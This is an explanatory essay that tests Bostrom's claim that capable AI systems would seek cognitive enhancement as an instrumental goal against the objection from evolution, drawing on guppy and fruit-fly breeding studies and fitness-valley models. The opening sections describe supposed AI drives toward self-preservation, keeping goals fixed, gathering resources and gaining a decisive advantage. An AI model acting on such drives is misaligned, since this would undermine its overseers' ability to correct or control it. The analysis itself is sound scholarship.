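# Natural selection, deliberate self-improvement and the instrumental value of cognitive enhancement

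## The claim about cognitive enhancement and the objection from evolution

Cognitive enhancement is any change that makes an agent better at learning, predicting or deciding. Extra hardware, a better method of reasoning or a tool such as a calculator can all have that effect. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in it because of a forecast that a capable enough AI system would have a reason to make itself more capable. The reason would follow from whatever other goal the system had, so nobody would need to program it to value learning for its own sake.

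One objection to this forecast comes from biology. Natural selection has acted on nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years, yet few lineages have evolved very large brains or a great ability to learn. Brains use a lot of energy, so perhaps intelligence is usually not worth the resources it requires, and an AI system deciding how to use its own resources would find the same. The objection is somewhat persuasive, but it is harder to state properly than it looks because it applies a conclusion about a process without goals to an agent that has them.

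### Why almost any goal might give a reason to become more intelligent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the reasoning behind the forecast in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. He distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. He argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. This seems to leave us no way of guessing what such a machine would do.

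Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis restores some of the lost predictability. Certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five of these convergent instrumental goals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He credits the underlying idea to Stephen Omohundro, who argued in two 2008 papers that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file their tax returns without feeling an urge to do so, because not filing would interfere with most other things they want.

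The case for cognitive enhancement is short. Better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, and better decisions make the agent more likely to reach its final goals, whatever they are. Decision theorists have a formal version for one ingredient of good decisions, which is information:

value of information = expected value of the best choice made with it − expected value of the best choice made without it

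Suppose an agent may open one of two boxes. One holds a prize worth 10, the other is empty, and the agent has no idea which is which. Opening either box is worth 5 on average. A reliable tip raises that to 10, so the tip has a value of 5. If the agent were going to open the left-hand box whatever it heard, the tip would be worth nothing. In the idealised model the value can never fall below zero, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned. (Bostrom notes that the idealisations often fail, for instance when other agents can see what this one knows.)

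The formula leaves out the price of the tip. An agent that has to pay 6 for it should guess instead, and Bostrom allows that an agent might prefer less intelligence if gaining more would require too great a sacrifice. His general claim is that many types of agent tend to value cognitive enhancement. He makes a much stronger claim only for an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence, with a decisive advantage over everyone else. He thinks such an agent would place a very high value on improving its own mind.

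### The objection in premises

A version of the biological objection appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong, under the essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, which dates from November 2011 or earlier. (An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself.) The essay itself argues that if each gain in intelligence takes a great deal of computation and a long search, a perfectly rational agent might do better to use the intelligence it already has, or to put its resources into something else, such as more efficient sensors.

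In the comments, one person claimed that general intelligence is instrumentally useful by definition. Another replied that it is useful but that only "a few tens of species" have developed it, which suggests that it generally has drawbacks. The first commenter objected that evolution perpetuates genomes rather than optimising for intelligence, and that it has not produced a counterpart of the atomic bomb or the Saturn V rocket either.

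The commenter replied with the good point that an AI system presumably would not optimise for intelligence any more than evolution does. A machine built to make paperclips would make itself exactly as intelligent as suits that purpose. Evolution is a very common optimising process, and high intelligence has rarely been worth the resources it takes. The commenter called this evidence weak, because the material a mind runs on makes a difference, but stood by the basic point.

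Replying that evolution never aimed at intelligence therefore doesn't answer the objection, because most of the agents Bostrom has in mind seek intelligence only as a means. The figure of a few tens of species is less well supported. The commenter gave no source for it, and any such count depends on the threshold chosen. If any learning at all is enough, a great many animals qualify.

Put as premises, the objection runs like this:

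1. Natural selection is an optimising process.
2. More intelligence would often help the organisms that selection shapes.
3. Selection has seldom built much intelligence, because intelligence costs too much.
4. So an optimising process need not seek intelligence, even where intelligence would help.

Read literally, the conclusion is modest, since it is true if even one optimising process does without much intelligence. Bostrom can accept it, because he never said that every optimiser seeks intelligence in every situation. To threaten his thesis, the objector needs a stronger claim, that AI systems with a wide range of goals probably would not seek to become more intelligent. That claim requires the further premise that where the disadvantages of intelligence have outweighed its benefits under natural selection, they would usually do so for a planning agent too. Premises 1 to 3 don't support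 this further premise, and most of the real disagreement is about it.

The commenter in the LessWrong exchange also argued against a stronger claim than Bostrom's. The commenter denied that becoming as intelligent as possible would generally be the best course for an optimiser. That is surely right, but Bostrom's general claim requires only that many agents would gain from becoming more intelligent than they currently are. The paperclip machine that stops at the level of intelligence best for making paperclips may have improved itself a great deal to reach that level.

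Premise 1 has its own problem, because "optimising" has a loose sense and a strict one. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, an essay that urges more care with evolutionary analogies for AI, quotes a strict definition from Hubinger and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimisation* (2019). On that definition, an optimiser is a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A chess program fits this definition, but natural selection does not fit easily, since no organism or population contains a representation of reproductive success against which selection scores the candidates. Hubinger and colleagues still treat evolution as an optimiser, and it obviously is one in the loose sense of a process that regularly pushes things towards a certain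 kind of result. The objection can survive on the loose sense, but the shared word does not justify applying conclusions about selection to planning without examining how each of them works.

### Selection and planning as procedures

Natural selection acts on a population of organisms with heritable differences. The test is whether each organism finds food, escapes predators and breeds in its actual environment. The variants that leave more copies of themselves persist. People call selection blind because no step involves a prediction.

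Biologists express the result of the test as fitness, or expected reproductive success. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) give a simple definition of fitness as the expected lifetime number of surviving offspring. They warn that this definition sometimes misleads, because genes also spread by helping relatives who carry copies of them, and because some genes spread without benefiting the organism. The simple definition is adequate for most purposes here.

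In an invented example, a population of birds hides seeds for the winter, and the ordinary bird leaves 2 surviving offspring on average. A new variant has a better memory. It recovers more seeds, which adds 0.10 offspring, but its extra brain tissue uses food that would otherwise have gone to the chicks, which takes away 0.15. The variant's fitness is therefore 1.95, or 97.5 per cent of the ordinary bird's. If offspring take after their parent and nothing else changes, then after a hundred generations the ratio of variant birds to ordinary ones will have dropped to about 8 per cent of its starting value (0.975 multiplied by itself a hundred times). The better memory still helps the variant birds recover seeds, but they become rarer because the extra brain tissue takes away more offspring than the memory adds.

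A planning agent chooses actions by predicting their consequences and comparing them with its goals. The variants it tests are candidate actions, which need to exist only as representations inside the agent. It carries out the action whose predicted consequences best fit its goals and discards the rest, having used only computation to evaluate them. If one of our birds could plan, it might estimate how many more seeds a better memory would recover and how much energy that memory would use, and conclude that it should look for a safer hiding place instead, without any chicks having to starve first.

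Planning is still worse than selection in at least one respect. A forecast can be wrong, so an agent may spend resources on an upgrade that never brings the expected benefit. Selection avoids this particular error because it depends on a trait's actual consequences, though only those that arise in the environment where selection takes place.

Both procedures also use the idea of a marginal return, the extra benefit from one more unit of investment. It can be small even when the total benefit is huge. A seed-hiding bird with no memory would starve, so memory as a whole is worth nearly everything to it, but in the example above the next small improvement would gain it 0.10 offspring and lose it 0.15. Premises 2 and 3 can therefore both be true, because intelligence can help a great deal while a little more of it does more harm than good. For the same reason, the claim that intelligence is useful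 does not show whether a given agent should get more of it.

### Three questions in one

The objection moves quickly because it treats three questions as if they were one.

We can't say whether the benefits of greater intelligence outweigh the drawbacks until we specify what counts as a benefit, for whom, and in what surroundings. The better memory did not lead to more offspring for that bird in that wood, but it might have in a wood with twice as many seeds.

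A change could be very beneficial and still never evolve. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) make this point about human traits in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, arguing that even if a trait would have suited our ancestors' environment, nothing guarantees that evolution would have found it. The word "because" in premise 3 obscures this possibility. Biologists observe that great intelligence is rare. Its disadvantages are one explanation, and a likely one in many lineages, but we would observe much the same rarity if selection had simply failed to produce it.

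Agents act on what they believe, so an agent may want a cognitive enhancement that would not help it. Someone may, for example, buy a brain training course that does nothing. An agent may also overlook an enhancement that would serve it well, although Bostrom thinks this gets less likely as agents get more intelligent, since recognising useful means is part of intelligence. Natural selection has no wants, so the question of whether it would want cognitive enhancement does not arise.

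The instrumental convergence thesis is mainly an answer to the last of these questions, and it rests on a view about what is usually beneficial. The objector observes that large brains are rare, infers that more intelligence is seldom beneficial, and concludes that an agent would seldom want it. Both inferences may be defensible, but each needs support beyond the observation. The first needs reason to think that evolution could have produced larger brains and that they were selected against because their drawbacks outweighed their benefits. The second needs reason to think that what helps wild animals leave offspring also helps an agent achieve its own goals in its own circumstances.

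### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg had already worked on a closely related puzzle about people. They ask why, if a proposed intervention such as a drug to improve memory really is an enhancement, we have not already evolved to be that way. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. They define an enhancement as an intervention that improves some part of the organism beyond its normal healthy state or gives it a new capacity, such as a magnetic sense. An enhancement in this sense need not be worth having. For example, an intervention that made people sweat more in the heat would count, even though few people would want it.

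They take the challenge seriously because evolution has produced systems, including the human brain, far beyond anything engineers have managed, and because even ordinary medicine, which mostly tries to repair what has broken, often does harm. So they compare evolution to a superb engineer and look for places where the comparison fails, because a much worse engineer might do better there. They find three kinds of answer to the challenge.

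*Changed trade-offs.* Evolution adapted humans to a different environment from the one they live in now. Adapting a design to new conditions can be much easier than creating it, just as putting new wheels on a car for icy roads takes far less skill than designing the car. For example, a longer period of brain growth in the womb would have made birth more dangerous for our ancestors, because a larger head is harder to pass through the birth canal, and it would have required extra food when food was often scarce. Caesarean sections and plentiful food have since eased both constraints.

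*Value discordance* is the mismatch between what evolution selected for and what people value. Most of us do not live chiefly to maximise our number of descendants, so a change that lowers fitness may still be an improvement by our own standards. Bostrom and Sandberg imagine a mediocre technician who could never design a good car but could turn a new BMW into a crude device for collecting rain. If the owner wants rainwater, the technician has enhanced the car.

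*Evolutionary restrictions.* People have tools, materials and techniques that evolution lacked. In their 2021 revision, Bostrom and colleagues rename this class "evolutionary incapacity" and add that people can start from a goal and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it. They are wary of relying on this answer too often, because evolution has often used primitive means to do things that engineers still cannot do with advanced ones.

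For some proposed enhancements, there is no good answer to the objection from evolution. Caffeine and modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, let people sleep less. If sleep served only to save energy, a well-fed person could safely sleep less. But sleep has other functions that scientists understand poorly, so Bostrom and Sandberg think reducing it might have worse side effects than a need for more calories.

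Bostrom and Sandberg devised this framework for human enhancement, so it needs some adjustment to address the objection about AI. The question becomes why selection so seldom gave animals more intelligence if more intelligence would benefit a planning agent. The same kinds of answer are available. The agent may have cheap electricity where an animal had to forage (changed trade-offs). Its goal may be to count grains of sand rather than to leave offspring (value discordance). It may be able to reach improvements that no series of mutations would have produced (evolutionary restrictions). To the extent that any of these holds, the rarity of large brains is weaker evidence against the value of more intelligence to the agent.

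The fit is imperfect in two ways. First, natural selection shaped the human body, so the body's lack of a useful-looking trait is evidence about the very thing the memory drug would alter. Natural selection never shaped the design of an AI system, so what animals lack is evidence about a different kind of system. To that extent, the challenge has less force against AI than against the drug. Second, however, meeting the challenge removes only one reason for doubt. An upgrade to an AI system with plentiful power and no interest in reproduction could still fail, interfere with something else the system relies on, or bring less benefit than better sensors bought for the same money.

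## What bigger brains and better learning cost animals

Biologists have good evidence that intelligence has drawbacks for animals, and weaker evidence that these drawbacks explain why so few animals are very intelligent. Most of the evidence comes from comparing species and from breeding small animals, such as guppies and fruit flies, for larger brains or better learning.

### Energy and time

An adult human brain is about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 to 25 per cent of its energy at rest. Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2022), in *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates*, note that this is ten times what one would expect from the brain's weight alone. The main reason is electrical signalling, especially across synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Humans are an extreme case. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts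 the brain's share of resting energy at 3 to 4 per cent in most mammals and about 8 per cent in monkeys and apes.

The share is higher still in babies. More than half is a safe estimate, but nobody seems to know the exact figure. *Sexual and Metabolic Differences in Hippocampal Evolution* gives more than 50 per cent for newborns, whose brains make up about 11 per cent of their weight. *The significance of the subplate* relies on an older estimate of 87 per cent at birth, falling to 44 per cent at the age of five. *Neuroprotective Role of Lactoferrin during Early Brain Development and Injury through Lifespan* describes the values for newborns and young children as still unclear.

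A brain also needs a constant supply of energy, because even a temporary interruption causes damage. Heldstab and colleagues report that fuel made from body fat can meet only about 60 to 70 per cent of the brain's needs. So even if an animal gets enough food over the year as a whole, it must still be able to feed its brain in the worst month.

Large brains also take longer to grow, and while they grow they use energy that would otherwise build the rest of the body. The young animal or its parents must supply this energy well before the young animal has learned to find food efficiently. Larger-brained mammals, birds, amphibians and fish breed later and less often than their smaller-brained relatives. They also tend to live longer as adults, which gives them more breeding seasons, but their maximum rate of reproduction is still commonly lower.

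### Where the energy comes from

Species with large brains must get the extra energy those brains use from somewhere. The best-known proposal for how they do this is the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler put forward in 1995. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2015) traces the hypothesis to a comparison of humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet the two species use very similar amounts of energy at rest per kilogram of body weight. Some other organ must therefore use less energy in humans, and Aiello and Wheeler proposed the gut, which also uses a lot of energy and is much smaller in humans. An animal can manage with a smaller gut if its food is rich and easy to digest, as meat is.

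In its original form, the hypothesis predicts that species with larger brains have smaller guts. According to Heldstab and colleagues, this holds in cichlid fish and in frogs and toads, but there is little or no evidence for it in birds, bats, primates or mammals in general. Comparisons that each covered more than 100 mammal species found instead that species with larger brains carry less body fat. The reviewers suggest that fat and intelligence are alternative ways of getting through a lean season. An animal can live off its fat, though carrying it makes the animal slower and easier to catch, or it can be clever enough to find other food. Humans have both large brains and a lot of fat, perhaps because walking on two legs takes little energy and hunting and gathering provides a lot of it.

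The reviewers prefer a broader idea, the expensive brain hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a species with a larger brain must either steadily take in more energy or use less on any other energy-intensive function, including growth and reproduction. This fits far more of the evidence, but partly because it is so permissive that savings on guts, fat, flight muscle or offspring would all be consistent with it.

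The idea that energy supply limits brain size makes some predictions that could have failed, mostly about how reliable that supply is. A study of 1,104 mammal species found that hibernators, which eat little or nothing for months, have smaller brains for their size than relatives that do not hibernate. Migratory birds have smaller brains than sedentary ones, and species that fly further have smaller brains still. Among mammals, brains are larger where the breeding male helps to raise the young. Help from other group members does not have the same effect, perhaps because it is less reliable, as older siblings tend to help less when food is short.

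Brains have shrunk in some lineages. This happened in fast-flying bats, probably because flight leaves them so little energy to spare. It also happened in the extinct dwarf hippos and cave goats that lived on small islands and could not leave when food ran out. These cases support the objection best because the ancestors already had larger brains. Evolution could clearly produce such brains, and they were very likely lost because they used too much energy.

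The general trend among vertebrates, though, is toward larger brains. More recently evolved lineages tend to have larger brains than the lineages they came from, and within lineages newer species tend to have larger brains too. Very large brains are rare, but selection has not held brains at a fixed modest size. Isler and van Schaik, in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, offer an explanation that fits both the trend and the rarity. If the benefits of better cognition are varied and available almost everywhere, then most of the variation in brain size among living primates may come from differences in how well each species can avoid the drawbacks of a larger brain. On this view, a small-brained primate would usually have benefited from a bigger brain but could not sustain one.

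All of this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show whether a rich diet allowed larger brains to evolve or larger brains helped animals get a rich diet. Healy and Rowe (2006), in *A critique of comparative studies of brain size*, reviewed more than 50 such analyses and found substantial problems, beginning with the assumption that everyone knows what a difference in brain size means. Heldstab and colleagues concede that most comparative methods show only that two traits evolved together. Finding out what a larger brain does to an animal requires an experiment.

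### Breeding guppies for larger brains

In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) bred guppies for larger and smaller brains. Guppies are small tropical fish that bear live young and breed quickly. The team started with three separate stocks of 75 pairs each, descended from wild fish caught in Trinidad. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so they let each pair produce at least two broods before dissecting the parents. From each stock, they bred one line from the offspring of the pairs with the largest brains for their body length and another from the offspring of the pairs with the smallest, which gave them three large-brained lines and three small-brained ones. A small population can change a good deal by chance, so a difference that appears in all three stocks is much more convincing than one that appears in a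 single stock.

After two generations, brains in the large-brained lines were 9 per cent larger than in the small-brained lines, while adult body size was the same. To test learning, the team placed a card with two symbols at one end of a tank and a card with four at the other, with food only at the end showing the number the fish was supposed to learn. They then removed the food and recorded which end each fish swam to first. The large-brained females did better. But the large-brained lines also had smaller guts, by 8 per cent in females and 20 per cent in males, and produced fewer offspring.

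The smaller guts seemed to support the original expensive-tissue hypothesis, but Aiello said in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was "a bit concerned with extending the conclusion beyond guppies". She wanted to see the same work done in mammals such as mice.

In a 2015 study, Kotrschal and colleagues tested whether large-brained guppies make up for their smaller guts by eating more or digesting their food better, and found no reliable difference between the lines in either. Large-brained females grew more slowly during their first ten weeks, but large-brained males did not, and fish that lived to two years ended up the same size whichever line they came from. Slow early growth may still be a handicap, because a young guppy's chances of surviving and the age at which it can breed both depend heavily on its size. Other work on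 these lines found that large-brained fish also have a weaker innate immune response.

The 9 per cent difference arose in two generations, too quickly for new mutations to explain it, so the original fish must already have carried the genetic variation for larger brains. Selection in the wild could therefore have made guppy brains somewhat larger but had not done so. This gives some support to the claim that the disadvantages of larger brains, rather than a lack of suitable variants, keep guppy brains at their present size.

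There is a complication in the 9 per cent figure, which compares the selected lines with each other and not with ordinary guppies. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2015), in *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*, give weights relative to the unselected stock after three generations:

| | Large-brained lines | Small-brained lines |
|---|---|---|
| Males | 3.9% heavier | 8.1% lighter |
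| Females | 4.0% heavier | 2.8% lighter |

About two thirds of the difference among males therefore comes from shrinkage in the small-brained lines. The experiments compare fish with slightly enlarged brains to fish with smaller than normal brains, so they are weaker evidence of what an ordinary guppy would gain or lose if its brain grew.

### Whether the larger brain is worth having

A larger brain might also help the fish survive, so its costs alone don't tell us whether it reduces fitness overall. For *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (2015), Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues put 800 adult guppies in each of six artificial streams, split equally by sex and between the large- and small-brained lines. After giving the fish six weeks to settle in, they added a pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies, to each stream and counted the survivors every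 week.

By week 20, an estimated 50.2 per cent of large-brained females were still alive, against 43.6 per cent of small-brained females. Among males the figures were 38.3 and 40.0 per cent, which is not a reliable difference. The researchers suspect that large-brained males lost any advantage they had because they are also more colourful, and so easier for predators to see. The females' advantage may not be due to intelligence alone. Fish from the large-brained lines also explore more and have a weaker hormonal response to stress, and nobody systematically watched how individual fish escaped.

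A rough calculation shows how the benefit of a larger brain could outweigh its costs in a stream with predators but not in one without. Suppose a female's fitness is just her chance of surviving multiplied by the number of offspring she has if she survives. With a predator in the stream, the large-brained females were about 15 per cent more likely to survive, so they would have higher fitness as long as they had no more than about 13 per cent fewer offspring (43.6 divided by 50.2 is 0.87). Before the predators arrived, about 99 per cent of the fish survived and brain size made no detectable difference, so any loss of offspring would give the large-brained females lower fitness.

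The experiment didn't measure fitness in this sense, because it tracked whether adults survived and not how many young they had. The fish also had nearly as much food as they could eat, which would hide much of the disadvantage of having to fuel a larger brain. But the dependence on local conditions is plausible, and wild guppies show something like it. Reyes, Bittar and colleagues (2022), in *Divergence in brain size and brain region volumes across wild guppy populations*, collected 360 fish from 18 populations in Colombia and found that brain size relative to body size varied with the type of habitat and the number of predator species living there. The proportions of the different brain regions also varied between the wild populations, although they had stayed the same in the selected laboratory lines.

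### Whether the larger-brained fish really learned better

Some critics doubt that the guppies with larger brains were any cleverer. *Costs and benefits of evolving a larger brain* (Healy and Rowe, 2013) raised several other explanations for the result of the learning test. The experimenters answered them, some more convincingly than others, in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013).

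Healy and Rowe suggested that the small-brained fish might not have eaten during training, in which case they had no opportunity to connect the symbols with food. The experimenters could rule this out because the fish got no other food, the team removed the leftovers after every trial, and all the fish ate every day. Healy and Rowe also objected that the symbols changed size between training and testing. The experimenters replied that this is a standard precaution to stop fish choosing by the size of the symbols instead of their number. They also replied, and this seems right, that the change might explain a failure to find a difference but not the difference they found.

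They had more trouble answering the suggestion that large-brained fish might simply prefer one of the numbers, without having learned anything. The team had tested untrained fish from the same lines and found no statistically significant preference linked to brain size (p = 0.192), whereas the trained fish did differ by brain size (p = 0.006). A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is really no difference. The result for untrained fish doesn't show that no such preference exists. A more direct test would be whether the gap between large- and small-brained fish was bigger among the trained fish than among the untrained ones.

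Hunger is also hard to rule out. Healy and Rowe argued that a fish whose brain uses more energy might need to eat more, and so get more practice at linking the symbols with food. In reply, the experimenters cited a test of 24 females in which the large-brained ones were no keener to eat. The larger feeding experiment of 2015 found no reliable difference either, although large-brained females ate more on average: 46.7 pellets per meal, compared with 37.4 for small-brained females, with a standard error of 7.3 on each figure. The gap could easily be chance, or it could be a real difference in appetite that the experiment was too small to confirm.

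In *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) describe a test that didn't involve food. Male guppies had to learn the route through a maze to reach a female, and the large-brained males learned it faster. But in a later experiment, described in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, brain size did not predict the strategies that the fish used. That experiment tested 96 females from the seventh generation and kept switching the rewarded option, so the fish had to unlearn what they had just learned.

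The larger brains probably helped with some kinds of learning, but the evidence that they helped with learning in general is thin. Brain size is easy to measure, but it leaves out how the tissue is organised and how many nerve cells it contains. By the fifth generation, the guppy lines differed by 15.4 per cent in relative brain size but by only 11.9 per cent in the number of neurons. Comparisons between species have the same weakness. Heldstab and colleagues regard brain size as a usable stand-in for intelligence across species, but they point out that group-living lemurs face social problems much like those of monkeys and have clearly smaller brains. The rarity of large brains is therefore rather weak evidence that intelligence is rare.

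### Breeding for learning itself

Other researchers have avoided the problem by selecting animals for how well they learn, without selecting for any particular change in the brain. *The quick are the dead*, a study of wild pheasants, summarises several of these experiments. Fruit flies bred for better learning had shorter lives, and their larvae competed less well for food. The larvae were at a disadvantage whether or not they used their ability to learn, so at least part of the disadvantage comes from simply having the ability. Flies bred for better long-term memory coped less well with drying out.

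The trade-off between learning and lifespan also appears in fruit flies from populations that had evolved longer lives, which Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008) tested in *Learning Ability and Longevity*. When young, these flies were almost 40 per cent worse than ordinary flies at learning to respond to a smell, though the difference disappeared as they aged. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that flies also became worse learners after adapting to poor food over many generations. Chance might explain why one set of flies had good learning and short lives, but it is much less likely to explain the matching result in separate populations that nobody had selected for learning.

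Better learning does not always do this much harm. *What are the costs of learning?* reports an experiment on a parasitoid wasp, an insect whose larvae develop inside other insects. Wasps bred to learn quickly lived as long as the controls, carried as many eggs and had as many offspring. The only sign of a disadvantage was that the ability gradually returned to its original level when the researchers stopped selecting for it, which suggests that the fast learners were leaving slightly fewer descendants. The wasps lived in comfortable conditions, so the disadvantage might be larger in the wild, but the experiment is a good reason not to treat the flies as typical of all animals.

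*The quick are the dead* mentions male roundworms bred to learn smells better, which were less active and survived less well but fathered more offspring. Selection doesn't maximise learning, lifespan or any other single trait, so we might call their learning useful for reproduction even though we would call it harmful if we judged it by survival.

Pheasants are among the few animals in which researchers have compared learning with survival in the wild. Researchers taught the birds an association, then reversed it, and later recorded how long each bird lived. Birds that were slower to learn the reversal survived longer. This might mean that quick learning has a drawback, such as using more energy, but the study did not measure how much energy fast and slow learners used. It might also mean that sticking with what has worked before is sensible in the woods, in which case slow reversal isn't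 a sign of lower intelligence. One species and one kind of task can't settle how learning affects fitness in nature. Comparisons between species suggest that larger brains are beneficial, since larger-brained vertebrates tend to have lower death rates and do better when they colonise new areas.

### Why most animals are only moderate learners

*Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* lists three possible reasons why most animals have stayed at a moderate level of learning. Selection may not consistently favor better learning, there may be too little of the kind of genetic variation that selection can act on, or the disadvantages of better learning may outweigh its benefits. The objection from evolution is based on the assumption that the third reason is the usual one.

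For small changes, the breeding experiments support that assumption fairly well. Guppies, flies and wasps all responded when breeders selected for larger brains or better learning, so the necessary genetic variation already existed. In most cases the improved animals did worse at something else that matters for reproduction. The experiments can't rule out weak selection pressure as part of the explanation, because the breeders applied pressure that was probably far stronger than any the animals had faced before.

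There is no comparable evidence for large changes. After three generations of selection, the large-brained guppies had brains about 4 per cent heavier than those of the original stock. That is enough to estimate the drawbacks of a slightly larger brain for a guppy living as guppies do now. But nobody has bred a guppy with a brain twice the normal size. Such a fish might be clever enough to live so differently that the drawbacks of a small increase would be a poor guide to whether the whole change was worthwhile.

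## Selection needs each step to pay, while a planner can invest ahead

A guppy with a brain twice the normal size might do very well, but producing one would probably take many mutations, and the early ones would have to persist in fish that did not yet have the later ones. A mutation that lowers fitness now tends to disappear, even if it could have led to something better. A planning agent may also face an upgrade that is useless until it is finished, but it can accept a loss now because it predicts a larger gain later.

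### Why selection cannot act on a future return

Suppose, with new numbers for the invented seed-hiding birds, that a much better memory requires two mutations. The ordinary bird still leaves 2 offspring. The first mutation adds brain tissue, which does nothing useful by itself and uses food, reducing the bird's offspring by 0.15. The second organises the extra tissue into a better memory, which adds 0.40 offspring, but it has no effect without that tissue. A bird with both mutations leaves 2.25 offspring, more than the ordinary bird.

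The first mutation appears in one bird. Birds that inherit it have to feed the extra tissue, so they leave 1.85 offspring on average, or 92.5 per cent as many as ordinary birds. After thirty generations, the ratio of these birds to ordinary ones falls on average to about a tenth of its starting value. The second mutation may appear at any time, but it is useless unless it appears in one of the few remaining birds with the extra tissue. Until then, the 0.40 offspring it would add can't help the first mutation spread, because no bird has had them.

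Selection can still favour some investments. Fitness covers an animal's whole life, so a gene that makes a young bird spend energy on growing its brain can spread if the benefit to the adult outweighs the early loss. Large-brained mammals, which grow slowly and breed late but tend to live longer, seem to be making this kind of investment. Hiding seeds in autumn is another example, and the bird doesn't need to understand why it does so. In each case the same animal, or at least the same set of genes, bears the loss and gets the benefit. But selection cannot preserve one heritable change for the sake of another that hasn't happened yet.

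### Fitness valleys

Biologists often picture the possible genetic make-ups of an organism as a landscape in which height stands for fitness. A fitness valley is a series of changes whose end state is better than the start but whose intermediate states are worse. If the intermediate states are only as good as the start, biologists call it a plateau. A population may be at a point where any one mutation lowers fitness, even though a higher peak is nearby. Bostrom and Sandberg call this entrapment in a local optimum.

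Bostrom and Sandberg's example is the human appendix. It has a limited role in the immune system, but it easily becomes infected, and without treatment the infection can kill, often at a young age. They think that having no appendix would have raised our ancestors' fitness. But a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected than a larger one, so each step towards losing the organ would have been harmful. Unless one mutation removed it altogether, selection would tend to keep it. A surgeon can remove the whole organ at once, so the patient never has to live with a smaller, riskier one.

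Because people with small appendixes had a higher risk of appendicitis, Bostrom and Sandberg infer that they also had lower fitness. They do not cite any measurement of how many children these people had.

Even when every step would raise fitness, the mutations involved may not have had time to spread. By Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent takes about 9,200 generations to spread from one in 10,000 members of a population to half of them. For humans, that is roughly 230,000 years. A mutation that raises fitness by 10 per cent takes only 92 generations.

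Nobody knows whether fitness valleys explain why so few animals are very intelligent. *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) notes that very little is known about which fitness landscapes are typical in nature. The breeding experiments on guppies and fruit flies don't settle the matter either. A slight increase in brain size or learning could harm an animal whether or not there was a higher fitness peak further on, and finding out whether there is one would require knowing the fitness of animals that do not exist.

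### Crossing a valley by chance

A population can sometimes cross a fitness valley by luck. Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2004), in *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics*, studied a simple version that arises in cancer. A population of cells starts as type 0, which can mutate to type 1, and type 1 can mutate to type 2. The type 1 cells may die out or take over the population, and either way they can produce a type 2 cell first. Biologists call it stochastic tunnelling when type 2 arises and spreads without type 1 ever having taken over.

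Weissman and colleagues calculated how long this takes in organisms that reproduce without sex. When an adaptation needs two mutations and the population is large but not enormous, the expected wait is approximately

generations = 1 / (N × µ₀ × p)

where N is the number of individuals, µ₀ is the rate at which the first mutation arises, and p is the chance that an individual with the first mutation founds a lineage that goes on to acquire the second one and spread. If the first mutation is harmless by itself, p is about √(µ₁s), where µ₁ is the rate of the second mutation and s is the fitness advantage of having both. If the first mutation lowers fitness by a substantial fraction δ, then p is about µ₁s/δ.

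The square root arises because harmless lineages grow and shrink at random. The chance that one lasts for T generations is about 1/T. One that does will have around T members for around T generations, which gives the second mutation about T² opportunities to occur. Success usually takes about 1/(µ₁s) opportunities, so the lineage has to last for about 1/√(µ₁s) generations, and the chance of that is √(µ₁s). A lineage with a harmful mutation is much less likely to succeed because selection almost always keeps it below about 1/δ members.

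Suppose that a population has 100,000 members, that each mutation occurs once in a million births, and that the finished adaptation raises fitness by 10 per cent. The formulas then give these waits:

| Effect of the first mutation by itself | Approximate wait in generations |
|---|---|
| Gives the full 10% advantage, so no second mutation is needed | 100 |
| None | 32,000 |
| Lowers fitness by 1% | 1,000,000 |
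| Lowers fitness by 10% | 10,000,000 |

If the first mutation is harmless, needing a second one-in-a-million mutation makes the wait only about 300 times longer, rather than a million times. There are also far more possible pairs of mutations than single mutations, so Weissman and colleagues think it plausible that a large population will sometimes cross a valley before it takes an uphill step that was already available. They cite evidence that influenza viruses do this.

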